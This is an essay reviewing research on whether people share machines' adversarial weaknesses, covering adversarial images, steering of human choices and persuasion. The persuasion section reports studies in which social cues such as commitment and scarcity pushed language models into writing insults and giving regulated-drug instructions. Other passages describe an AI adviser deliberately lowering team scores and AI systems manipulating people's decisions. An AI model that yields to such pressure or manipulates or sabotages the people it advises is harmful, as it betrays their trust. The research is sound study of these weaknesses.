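In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argues that human minds escape Gödel's limit. Any machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a set of axioms and rules. If the machine is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence, but a person, he says, can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concludes that the machine is not an adequate model of the mind. Adding the sentence as an axiom creates a new machine, to which the same argument applies.

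Turing had already called such a victory a "petty triumph", because a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone them all. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to outdo them all, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must have a particular machine in view, and one difference is enough to show that the mind isn't that machine.

Lucas's argument has a gap, however. He can prove that the Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, he has to know that the machine is consistent, and he admits that there is no absolute proof of this. If the machine is supposed to be a model of Lucas, he has to know that his own reasoning is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports two of his replies. One is that people treat their inconsistencies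 as mistakes and usually correct them. The other is that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if we do have to assume it, the assumption could be false. The encyclopedia also describes Paul Benacerraf's objection that we might be machines too complicated for us to construct our own Gödel sentence.

C. H. Whiteley's reply, also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), likened Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley offered this sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so if he is consistent, he can't assert it. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone else can say so. This puts Lucas in the same position as his machine, though the sentence reveals no weakness in his mathematics. A defender of Lucas could reply that a Gödel sentence is a precise statement about numbers, while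 Whiteley's depends on what "assert" means. But Whiteley's example shows that being unable to consistently assert one truth doesn't make something a machine.

### Telling people what they will do

In 1960, the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay made a related argument about predicting a person's choices. Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of Anna's brain and correctly calculates that she will choose tea. If the scientist tells her and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state used for the calculation, so the prediction may fail. The scientist could allow for the effect of her belief, but the new prediction would be correct only if she believed it, so she would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction of her choice that Anna would be wrong to reject.

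This doesn't show that her choice lacks physical causes. If the scientist seals the prediction in an envelope, it can be right every time. A device with no will can also defeat an announced prediction. Suppose a predictor has to press a red or green button to show which lamp will light, and each button is wired to the lamp of the other colour. Every prediction will be wrong, though the device is completely predictable to anyone who knows the wiring and doesn't announce a prediction.

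Some announced predictions are correct because the person doesn't want to defeat them. Even a contrary person can be predicted correctly if the forecast is a probability. Suppose that when Anna is told she will choose tea with probability p, she chooses it with probability 1 − p. If she is told 90%, the true probability is 10%, but if she is told 50%, the forecast is correct. More generally, if the probability that she chooses tea varies continuously with the announced probability, at least one announcement will be correct.

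## Human vision tested with adversarial images

Optical illusions fool people, but they rarely look like slightly altered photographs. Such alterations raise two separate questions: whether any can be crafted to make people misjudge a photograph, and whether the ones that fool networks also fool people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) point out that people sometimes misclassify things and so may have adversarial examples of their own, but that these needn't be the ones that fool networks.

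Nearly all the experiments address the second question, because researchers can compute a network's gradients but not a brain's. They craft images to fool networks and then show them to people, which is a transfer attack. If the attack fails, people may still have weaknesses that the networks don't share.

Under the usual definition, an adversarial example must leave a person's judgement unchanged, so no adversarial example could fool a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) instead treats the original photograph's label as correct and keeps the changes small enough that people with unlimited time generally still give that label.

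### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues designed their images to fool ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. They let colour values change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and enough for people to notice.

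The 38 participants had to choose between two classes for each picture: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of high-contrast random patterns. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so small effects become measurable. The short exposure also gives the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lacked.

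People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but any damage to a picture makes it harder to recognise. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks that had not been used to create them on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. The upright ones also caused more human errors than the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues report a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in their first experiment, which appears to use the same data because its group sizes match those in this study.

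Another condition gives better evidence that the perturbation steers people's choices. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". If the alteration only damaged the picture, they should have chosen each answer about equally often. In all three groups they chose the targeted class more than half the time, though this bias was reliable only in their quicker answers.

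A weakness of the flipped control is that an upright perturbation may cover the details that distinguish a dog from a cat, while a flipped one covers something else. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The researchers accept that covered details may explain part of the original effect.

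Most of the images stopped working when people had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback in the brain may make people robust once it has time to act, or that people may remain vulnerable to other images that a search against networks without feedback doesn't find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Guessing a network's label

People may be able to tell how a network labeled an image without being fooled by the image themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people and five collections of images. The first experiment used 48 fooling images made by evolutionary search. Participants saw each image with two labels, the network's own and one from another image, and guessed which the network had given. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When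 participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them still did better than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the 88% is a share of people, not of answers. Someone who guesses among 48 labels on 48 images will match the network about once, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with it, along with half of those with exactly one. By this rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants who chose among 48 labels matched it on half or more of the images.

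Agreement also varied widely between images. A few looked like the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence, but for 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people used colours and simple shapes to rule out labels that obviously didn't fit. They tested this with ten of the images, including a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano with over 99% confidence. When the alternatives were three random labels, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives fitted the image about as well, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the curve, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

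Another experiment used new images that looked like television static, and people did not match any of them to the network's label more often than chance. Using images on which ten networks agreed did not help. When people chose between competing labels for these images, they picked the networks' label less often than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues picked the competing labels by eye, and tempting labels could lower agreement between people and networks even for an image that people partly understand. But the networks had the same labels among their 1,000 options and still assigned their own with near certainty. People evidently notice some of the cues that networks use, but don't recognize an object from them.

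Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, whereas a classifier must output one of its labels. They also doubt that people could decipher the faint changes, spread across a whole photograph, that made adversarial examples famous.

### Choosing between nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether such faint changes affected people's choices, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Because both versions showed the same thing, participants couldn't choose between them by the subject of the photograph. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of choices that matched the networks' predictions, averaged over the four budgets.

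| The two versions | Example of the question | People | Predicted choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more and less cat-like to networks | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 53–55 |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and with the same change flipped left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 55–57 |
| An omelette altered towards "cat" and towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 389 | 55–57 |

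The designs make up for each other's weaknesses. In the first, an alteration might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second rules that out by giving both versions the same pattern, flipped in one of them. A control experiment found that the unflipped versions looked more distorted, but that people weren't choosing on that basis. The third design is the most convincing, because people's answers about the same pair of pictures changed with the question. However, picking the more cat-like omelette is an odd task, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways.

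The bias grew with the budget, but it was detectable even at 2 steps out of 255. At that budget, people in the third design chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. In the same two-way choice, a network that the researchers hadn't used to craft the images chose it on 85.3% of trials.

People can show a 52% preference without ever mistaking an omelette for a cat. If the perturbation determines their answer on 4% of trials and they guess on the rest, they will choose the predicted picture on 4% + 48% = 52% of trials. By the same calculation, the perturbation determines the network's choice on about 71% of trials. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name single altered pictures, participants made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. A smaller budget can be enough to change a network's label for a single picture.

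The result still bears on whether people and networks share weaknesses, because if the perturbations were noise to people, the bias would be zero, however many people took part. People seem to respond slightly to some of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, perhaps without noticing. But the overlap is modest, with a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.29 between how strongly individual images biased people and how strongly they biased the unused network.

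Changes crafted with transformers were at least as effective as those crafted with convolutional networks, even though the visual cortex inspired the design of convolutional networks. In a direct comparison, 396 people chose between a version made with a transformer and one made with a convolutional network. They chose the transformer's version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks share a sensitivity to statistical patterns in natural images, and that similar wiring isn't the main reason for it.

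Both this team and Elsayed's suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. Neither team tested this, and a shift in how cat-like people find a picture of an omelette is weak evidence for it.

### Larger changes designed with robust networks

Faint changes no longer fool a network after adversarial training, so a perturbation that fools it has to resemble the target class, just as samples from the perceptual manifolds of the most robust networks look like recognisable animals. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether these perturbations also affect people.

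In the experiment, 119 people recruited online saw pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. PGD altered each picture by a vector of length up to 30. A change of length 30, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, shifts each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. It is about five times as long as the longest change the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people from recognising the object.

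When images were changed to disrupt their original category, about 90% of people's answers no longer named that category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Changes of the same size made using an ordinarily trained network had very little effect, as did blending in part of a photograph from the target category. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on brief viewing the way Elsayed and colleagues' effect seems to.

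Robust networks therefore predict human responses much better than ordinary ones. But people made as many errors as a second robust network of the same design only when the images were changed about twice as much.

It is less clear whether these people were fooled. If the search drew dog-like features on a photograph of a frog, "dog" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. The human check in the 2024 scaling study found the same ambiguity on CIFAR-10. Gaziv and colleagues take the original category as correct, which is a sensible way to measure how far an answer moves but doesn't establish that the new answer is wrong. The finding is best read as evidence that human categories are not stable under every change of this size.

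### Recordings from monkeys

Electrodes in a monkey's brain let researchers detect effects that don't show up in behaviour. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in this area of the macaque brain. They then used the network to alter pictures, trying to turn human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and noise into human faces.

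The altered pictures changed people's categorisation more than half the time in all three directions. The method did better than simply blending in a picture of the target only when turning human faces into monkey faces, the hardest direction. Turning noise into a face was the easiest, perhaps because people readily see faces in random patterns and the instructions had told them to look for one. Only four or five people judged each picture, and Veerabadran and colleagues note that the changes weren't subtle.

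In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a way to craft image perturbations that alter the activity of primate neurons. They found the neurons about as susceptible as units in adversarially trained networks. This challenges the hope that copying the brain's visual representations would make networks safe. Monkeys and people may still misclassify pictures less easily than those networks do, since a decision draws on a very large number of neurons and the errors in single ones may cancel.

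The most detailed recordings come from Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, who ran six experiments on three macaques. Each took two days:

1. On the first day, they recorded how about ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex responded to at least 10,000 photographs.
2. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses, so that its outputs predicted the activity at each site.
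3. They ran PGD on new photographs to raise the predicted activity at chosen sites while keeping the others nearly unchanged.
4. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs and compared the responses.

They measured the effect in standard deviations of the activity that ordinary photographs cause. Nearly all normal responses fall within a range of about four standard deviations. In one experiment, they targeted three sites one at a time and raised average activity by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. At the first site, the original photographs produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes per second, and the altered ones produced 514 on average. When a target combined several sites, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change.

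The researchers found the alterations nearly imperceptible but didn't test what the monkeys perceived. If the monkeys saw the same objects as before, activity in this region can change a great deal without changing perception. A strong effect on neurons therefore doesn't show that an image is a successful adversarial example.

The network also predicted larger and more precise effects than the electrodes measured. It predicted that no single pattern would work on every photograph, so each picture needed its own search. According to Reznik and colleagues, Prince and colleagues found in 2026 that adversarially trained networks give stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones do. This matches the behavioural results in people.

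### Images on which networks disagree

These results suggest that robust networks and primates have something in common, but an image crafted with one network tests only how that network represents a category. A harder test uses controversial stimuli, which are images optimised so that two models classify them differently with high confidence. At least one of the models must then classify the image differently from people.

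Early studies with controversial stimuli compared small networks on digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. When one network was robust and the other wasn't, people tended to agree with the robust one. Comparing two robust networks often produced images in which people recognised nothing, so researchers could learn little from their answers about where people draw the line between categories. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of objects, for pictures that two classifiers would label differently, for example as "lion" and "race car".

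The experiment used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, which form six pairs. With eight categories, there are 56 ways to give the two models in a pair different targets. Three images for each combination of pair and targets made 1,008 images. Sixty people, ten per image, then chose between the two target categories with no time limit.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images crafted to make it disagree with another. These rates alone don't show that the classifiers do no better than chance, because the average had to be 50%. The two classifiers behind an image give opposite answers, so a person's choice matches exactly one of them. If people agreed with one classifier on 70% of a pair's images, they would agree with the other on 30%.

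The design still allowed an individual model to score well above 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the models, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. All four models scored far below this, even on images that all ten people had classified the same way. No model in the set was therefore clearly more humanlike than the others, but the 50% average doesn't measure how much the models differ from people.

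A more informative comparison used 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants' answers matched 81.3% of the time. The rate for individual models ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, and it wasn't higher for more robust models. This makes sense, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images close to ordinary photographs, and these images can lie far from any of them.

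The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the models. The images exploit disagreements between robust ImageNet classifiers, and the 17 models tested were also robust ImageNet classifiers. Reznik and colleagues excluded close relatives of two of the models used to generate the images, but the rest may share some of the same weaknesses. Nobody had searched for images that would divide people. The 14-point gap therefore shouldn't be taken as a general measure of the difference between human and machine vision. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from blurred, low-contrast and otherwise distorted photographs that weren't designed to fool either people or models. People's errors resembled one another's more than any model's errors resembled people's.

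### No gradients from a human brain

A fair comparison between human and network vision would require attacks on people as direct as the white-box attacks on networks. Reznik and colleagues cite Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because no one can target them. If so, an image that fools one person might have no effect on another, and a test that averages over people would miss these individual weaknesses.

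People are poor targets for black-box attacks too. Square Attack may need up to 5,000 queries for one picture, and it uses the network's exact scores. A person gives only a choice, gets tired and remembers the picture. Small effects are also hard to detect. Distinguishing a 52% preference from 50% by two standard errors takes 2,500 answers for each candidate perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect their effect because they combined the answers of hundreds of people.

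Researchers can instead fit a substitute network to one person's answers and attack that network. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They first showed 246 people online digits that lay between two classes, such as 3 and 5, and collected 116,715 answers. Networks adjusted to individual people predicted those people's answers about 5 points better than a network adjusted to the whole group.

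In the laboratory, 18 people then classified about 500 digits each. The researchers fitted a network to each person's answers and generated new digits that one member of a pair should read as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 5. The two people split between the intended readings about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set of digits. When they split, each person gave the reading intended for them about 12 percentage points more often than before.

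These gains are small, and no answer can be wrong when the digit is ambiguous. But the gains show that a few hundred answers contain usable information about how one person's vision differs from another's. Applying the method to faint changes in clear photographs would come closer to a direct attack on a person's vision.

An attack can also lose much of its effect when it is designed on a substitute model. Gaziv and colleagues simulated their monkey experiment with units from the network itself in place of neurons, so the only source of error was the fitting. Even with as much fitting data as all of ImageNet, the ratio of intended to unintended change was five times lower than predicted. Someone with real gradients from a brain might therefore find much more effective images than these experiments did, and a failed transfer attack sets no upper limit on how easily a person can be fooled.

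## Human reasoning and choice under crafted inputs

Simple repeated choices are easier to attack through a substitute network than vision is, because a very small network can predict them from a few hundred people's data. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used such a network to train a program that steers people's choices. This is the closest human parallel so far to a search-based attack.

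### A program trained to steer choices

Their method has three stages:

1. They recorded people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions and trained a recurrent network to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, and here the list summarises what the player has done and earned so far. The largest network they considered had ten units.
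2. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated player earned or saw next, and it scored when the player behaved as the researchers wanted.
3. New participants played against the finished adversary. In two of the three games, the first network tracked each person's choices so that the adversary could adapt to them.

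| Game | People in the training data | People steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | On average, 70% of a person's choices were the target, against 50% with no preference |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a selfish partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |
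| Investing with a fair partner | 232 | 155 | Earnings were more equal than with a random partner |

In the first game, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times and earned a cent for each smiley face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, but a reward counted towards the total even if nobody collected it. If the target is the left square and a participant has just chosen it six times in a row, they will probably choose it again, so the adversary puts a reward on the right, where it will go unnoticed. It places rewards on the left when the participant is likely to find them.

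Whether the participants made a mistake is debatable. Someone who finds that the left square is rewarded more often has good reason to choose it, and their only error is assuming that the rewards don't depend on their own earlier choices. A perturbed photograph, by contrast, still contains the evidence for the right answer. But the adversary exploited something particular to people. It achieved only 55.2% against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, while an adversary trained against Q-learning achieved 73.4%.

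In the second game, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols. It placed more of them late in the session, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that participants couldn't just stay alert for one short stretch. The effect was about two extra errors per person. Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the two groups at different times, so differences between the groups may explain part of the effect.

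The third game has ten rounds. In each one, an investor receives 20 units and sends some to a partner, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner returns as much as they like. If the investor sends 10 units and the partner returns 10 of the resulting 30, both end the round with 20. The selfish adversary, playing the partner, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round.

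Steering people's choices may not require a search. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, wrote a rule by hand for a competition that used the two-choice game. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* had set out the competition's terms in 2019. The rule rewards the target side at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and breaks off the pattern whenever the participant switches sides. The 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had achieved. Participants who split their choices roughly evenly collected 28 rewards on average and the rest collected 24.6, so the bias cost about three cents.

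In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, the competition's organisers nevertheless concluded that quantitative models of choice were the most successful approach. The two conclusions may refer to different parts of the competition, because some entries fixed every reward in advance, while the hand-written rule reacted to each choice.

An adversary can also do damage by giving advice. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked normally with teams of people for ten rounds, then tried to lower their scores for the next fifteen. When it used a model of the team learned from data, scores fell significantly below the level projected from the first ten rounds. The drop was smaller and could have been due to chance when the model was based on psychological theory instead. Only 25 teams took part, and the projection assumes that they would otherwise have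 kept up their earlier performance.

### Persuading people and models

Language models respond to some of the same social pressures as people. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 28,000 conversations. The user asked for either an insult or instructions for making a regulated drug. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone without the persuasive cue. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

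In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in 126,000 conversations about regulated substances. They found that persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The researchers had chosen substances for which models neither always refused nor always complied. This left room for wording to matter, so the effect on a typical harmful request could be smaller.

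The table gives compliance without and with each cue, in per cent.

| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Drugs, three reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 32 → 72 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment (a milder request comes first) | 19 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking (praise) | 28 → 50 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity (a favour comes first) | 12 → 23 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 13 → 85 | 54 → 63 |
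| Social proof (others have done it) | 90 → 96 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity (a family tie or closeness) | 2 → 47 | 23 → 45 |

Meincke and colleagues don't claim to know whether similar behaviour in models and people has a similar cause. They suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts and return favours, and that the people who rate answers during training reward socially cooperative ones. On this account, the models have learned what people do under social pressure, without necessarily having whatever makes people do it.

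The size of the effects is one reason to doubt a shared cause. Meincke and colleagues describe the effects on GPT-4o mini as about ten times larger than is usual in experiments on people. The model was also extremely sensitive to wording unrelated to persuasion. Across the seven controls for the insult, compliance ranged from 2% to 90%, a wider spread than the average effect of persuasion. The effect shrank to 28 percentage points when the researchers added other insults and drugs, and in a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped only about half the time.

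Commitment may affect people and language models for different reasons. People who have agreed to a small request are thought to agree to a larger one partly because they want to act consistently. With a language model, a transcript in which an assistant has just complied may make another compliant answer more likely, much as repeating a sentence makes further repetition more likely. Researchers could test this by giving the model a conversation in which a different assistant granted the milder request. If compliance rose just as much, the effect could be explained without assuming that the model tries to be consistent with its own past behaviour.

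Recognising the tactic didn't reliably protect the reasoning models. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up", but praise still raised compliance on average.

Models can also manipulate people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed purchases and personal conflicts with an AI system. Systems with a hidden manipulative aim shifted people's choices and ratings. A system that had only the aim had about as much effect as one that also had established psychological strategies.

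### Easy questions and consistency

People are often assumed to be reliable on simple questions, where models sometimes fail absurdly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks are grouped into 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They solved an average of 85.8% of families when solving a family required answering all four questions correctly four times each.

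A model must give sixteen correct answers to solve a family. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would solve only about 61% of the families. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. In most families where a leading model made any error, it failed only one of the four questions, and different models often failed the same one.

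The results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people answered each original question once, without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the leading models. Kelly and colleagues didn't give them the variants or test them again. The selection of questions also favoured people, because every question had made at least one model fail during development, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four people had solved its original question.

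The study shows that people and models tend to find different things difficult. On the full set of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The models did best on mathematics and worst on vision, where they made 73% of their errors. But some errors were alike. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened, and models sometimes gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key detail had been changed.

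In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), people took the same reasoning test twice. The average distance between answer patterns was about 11.5 units for two different people and 9.0 for one person's two attempts. A person's two sets of answers were therefore more alike than those of two different people, but not by much.

### Illusions, seizures and exaggerated signals

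Some human failures resemble those of networks but have different mechanisms. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. Someone who has measured the lines still sees a difference but knows they are equal. An image classifier makes no second judgement of this kind that could correct its first.

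Many illusions come from assumptions that usually help. A grey patch in shadow looks lighter than an equally bright patch in full light because the visual system corrects for the shadow. The correction misjudges the light reaching the eye, but it is a good guess about the surface. Networks that rely on non-robust features also use cues that normally predict the right answer. Unlike those features, the cues in an illusion are visible to people, and artists and psychologists discovered many of them without a computer search.

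Flashing images can cause physical harm without causing any error of judgement. On 16 December 1997, an episode of *Pokémon* on Japanese television alternated red and blue about 12 times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took nearly 700 viewers to hospital, most of them children, though not all of the viewers had seizures. Rapid flashes make large groups of neurons in the visual cortex fire together. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, which affects only about one person in 4,000, this activity can spread into a seizure. The defence is simple because the dangerous property is easy to measure. British broadcasters, for example, generally have to avoid more than three flashes a second.

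Responses to exaggerated stimuli are closer to the failures of KataGo, which had never trained against large rings of stones. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands. A simple rule such as "peck at red, moving, high-contrast things" works well in a nest. Because painted rods don't appear there, natural selection didn't correct the chicks' response to them, just as training doesn't correct a network's response to inputs that never occur in training.

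The loss of meaning when a person repeats a word only superficially resembles the repeated-token failure in language models. Psychologists usually attribute it to the brain responding less to a repeated stimulus, a response that recovers after a short rest. The failure in models comes from how they distinguish the first token from the rest.

### The image that kills

In David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), a picture kills anyone who looks at it because the brain can't safely process the pattern. Such images, often called basilisks after the mythical creature with a deadly gaze, are fictional. The story uses the language of Gödel's theorem, but that theorem is about what can be proved from a set of axioms and gives no reason to think an image could kill.

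The *Pokémon* broadcast is the nearest real case to a still picture whose content harms viewers, but its harm came from flashing and affected a small group with a known susceptibility. Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs drove some neurons in monkeys well beyond their normal range, but strong activity at a few sites in the visual system isn't evidence of injury.

A basilisk would be more plausible if a brief look at a still image caused lasting changes in the brains of healthy animals, if those changes grew stronger as a search improved the image, and if the effect carried over to animals not used in the search. No such evidence is known, and even if it were found, researchers would still need to show how activity in the visual system could disrupt breathing or heartbeat in a brain without epilepsy.

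### What protects people

An attacker can copy a network, query it millions of times and reset it after every attempt. Dezfouli and colleagues could train the adversary in their two-choice task for up to 900,000 iterations only because it played against a model of human behaviour. The model was imperfect, and the adversary's success rate fell from 76.4% against simulated players to 70% against real ones.

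People also differ more from one another than copies of a network do. An input that defeats one copy of a model will usually defeat the others, while a trick that works on one person may fail on another. This variation protects a population better than it protects any one person, who may still fall for a given trick.

Memory can protect a target or help an attacker. A person who has lost money to a dishonest partner becomes wary, while a chatbot without stored memories retains nothing from earlier conversations, so an attacker can fail in 50 conversations without arousing suspicion in the next. But the selfish adversary in the investment game succeeded because people remembered its early generosity. Con artists and cults also build trust over weeks or years and adapt to how their targets behave, so their methods resemble a long interactive attack more than an adversarial photograph.

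Looking again and asking someone else are more dependable protections. Most of the images that misled people in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment no longer did so when people had time to look. Participants in the two-choice game had no one to ask, and their only information was the rewards, which the adversary controlled. Outside a laboratory, people can check a price elsewhere or call a friend, which is presumably why swindlers insist on urgency and secrecy. Developers can give models some of the same protections by letting them search for evidence or having a different model review their decisions, although two models with similar training may share a weakness.

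### Personalised manipulation

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worries that AI will remove these protections. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he imagined a system that uses a person's online history to generate video, sound and text tailored to that person's brain. He said "I wouldn't stand a chance" against such a system. He offered adversarial images as a hint that highly targeted control of a neural system is possible.

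The images are weak evidence for this because the faintest changes shifted people's choices by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Sohl-Dickstein's other example, losing two hours to scrolling through Twitter, is more relevant but doesn't involve adversarial perturbations. Twitter ranks existing posts, and people keep reading because they find them interesting or infuriating.

Effects on choice also tend to shrink outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' rule shifted choices by 1.16 standard deviations in a game where it controlled every reward. They also cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a different default option) that found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, adding psychological strategies to a simple manipulative aim made little difference, so personal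 tailoring might add little too.

But the same trial supports part of the worry, since an ordinary conversation with a manipulative system was enough to shift decisions. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people can try many approaches and record which ones work, so it can make far more queries than any experimenter. It could also use its much richer data to fit models to individual users, as Dezfouli and colleagues did to players of a game.

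The experiments so far don't measure how much personalisation adds. A good test would randomly assign people to a generic message or one tailored to them, both from the same system and with the same aim. Participants would make a decision that costs them real money, with time to reconsider and permission to ask others. Researchers would check weeks later whether the effect had lasted.
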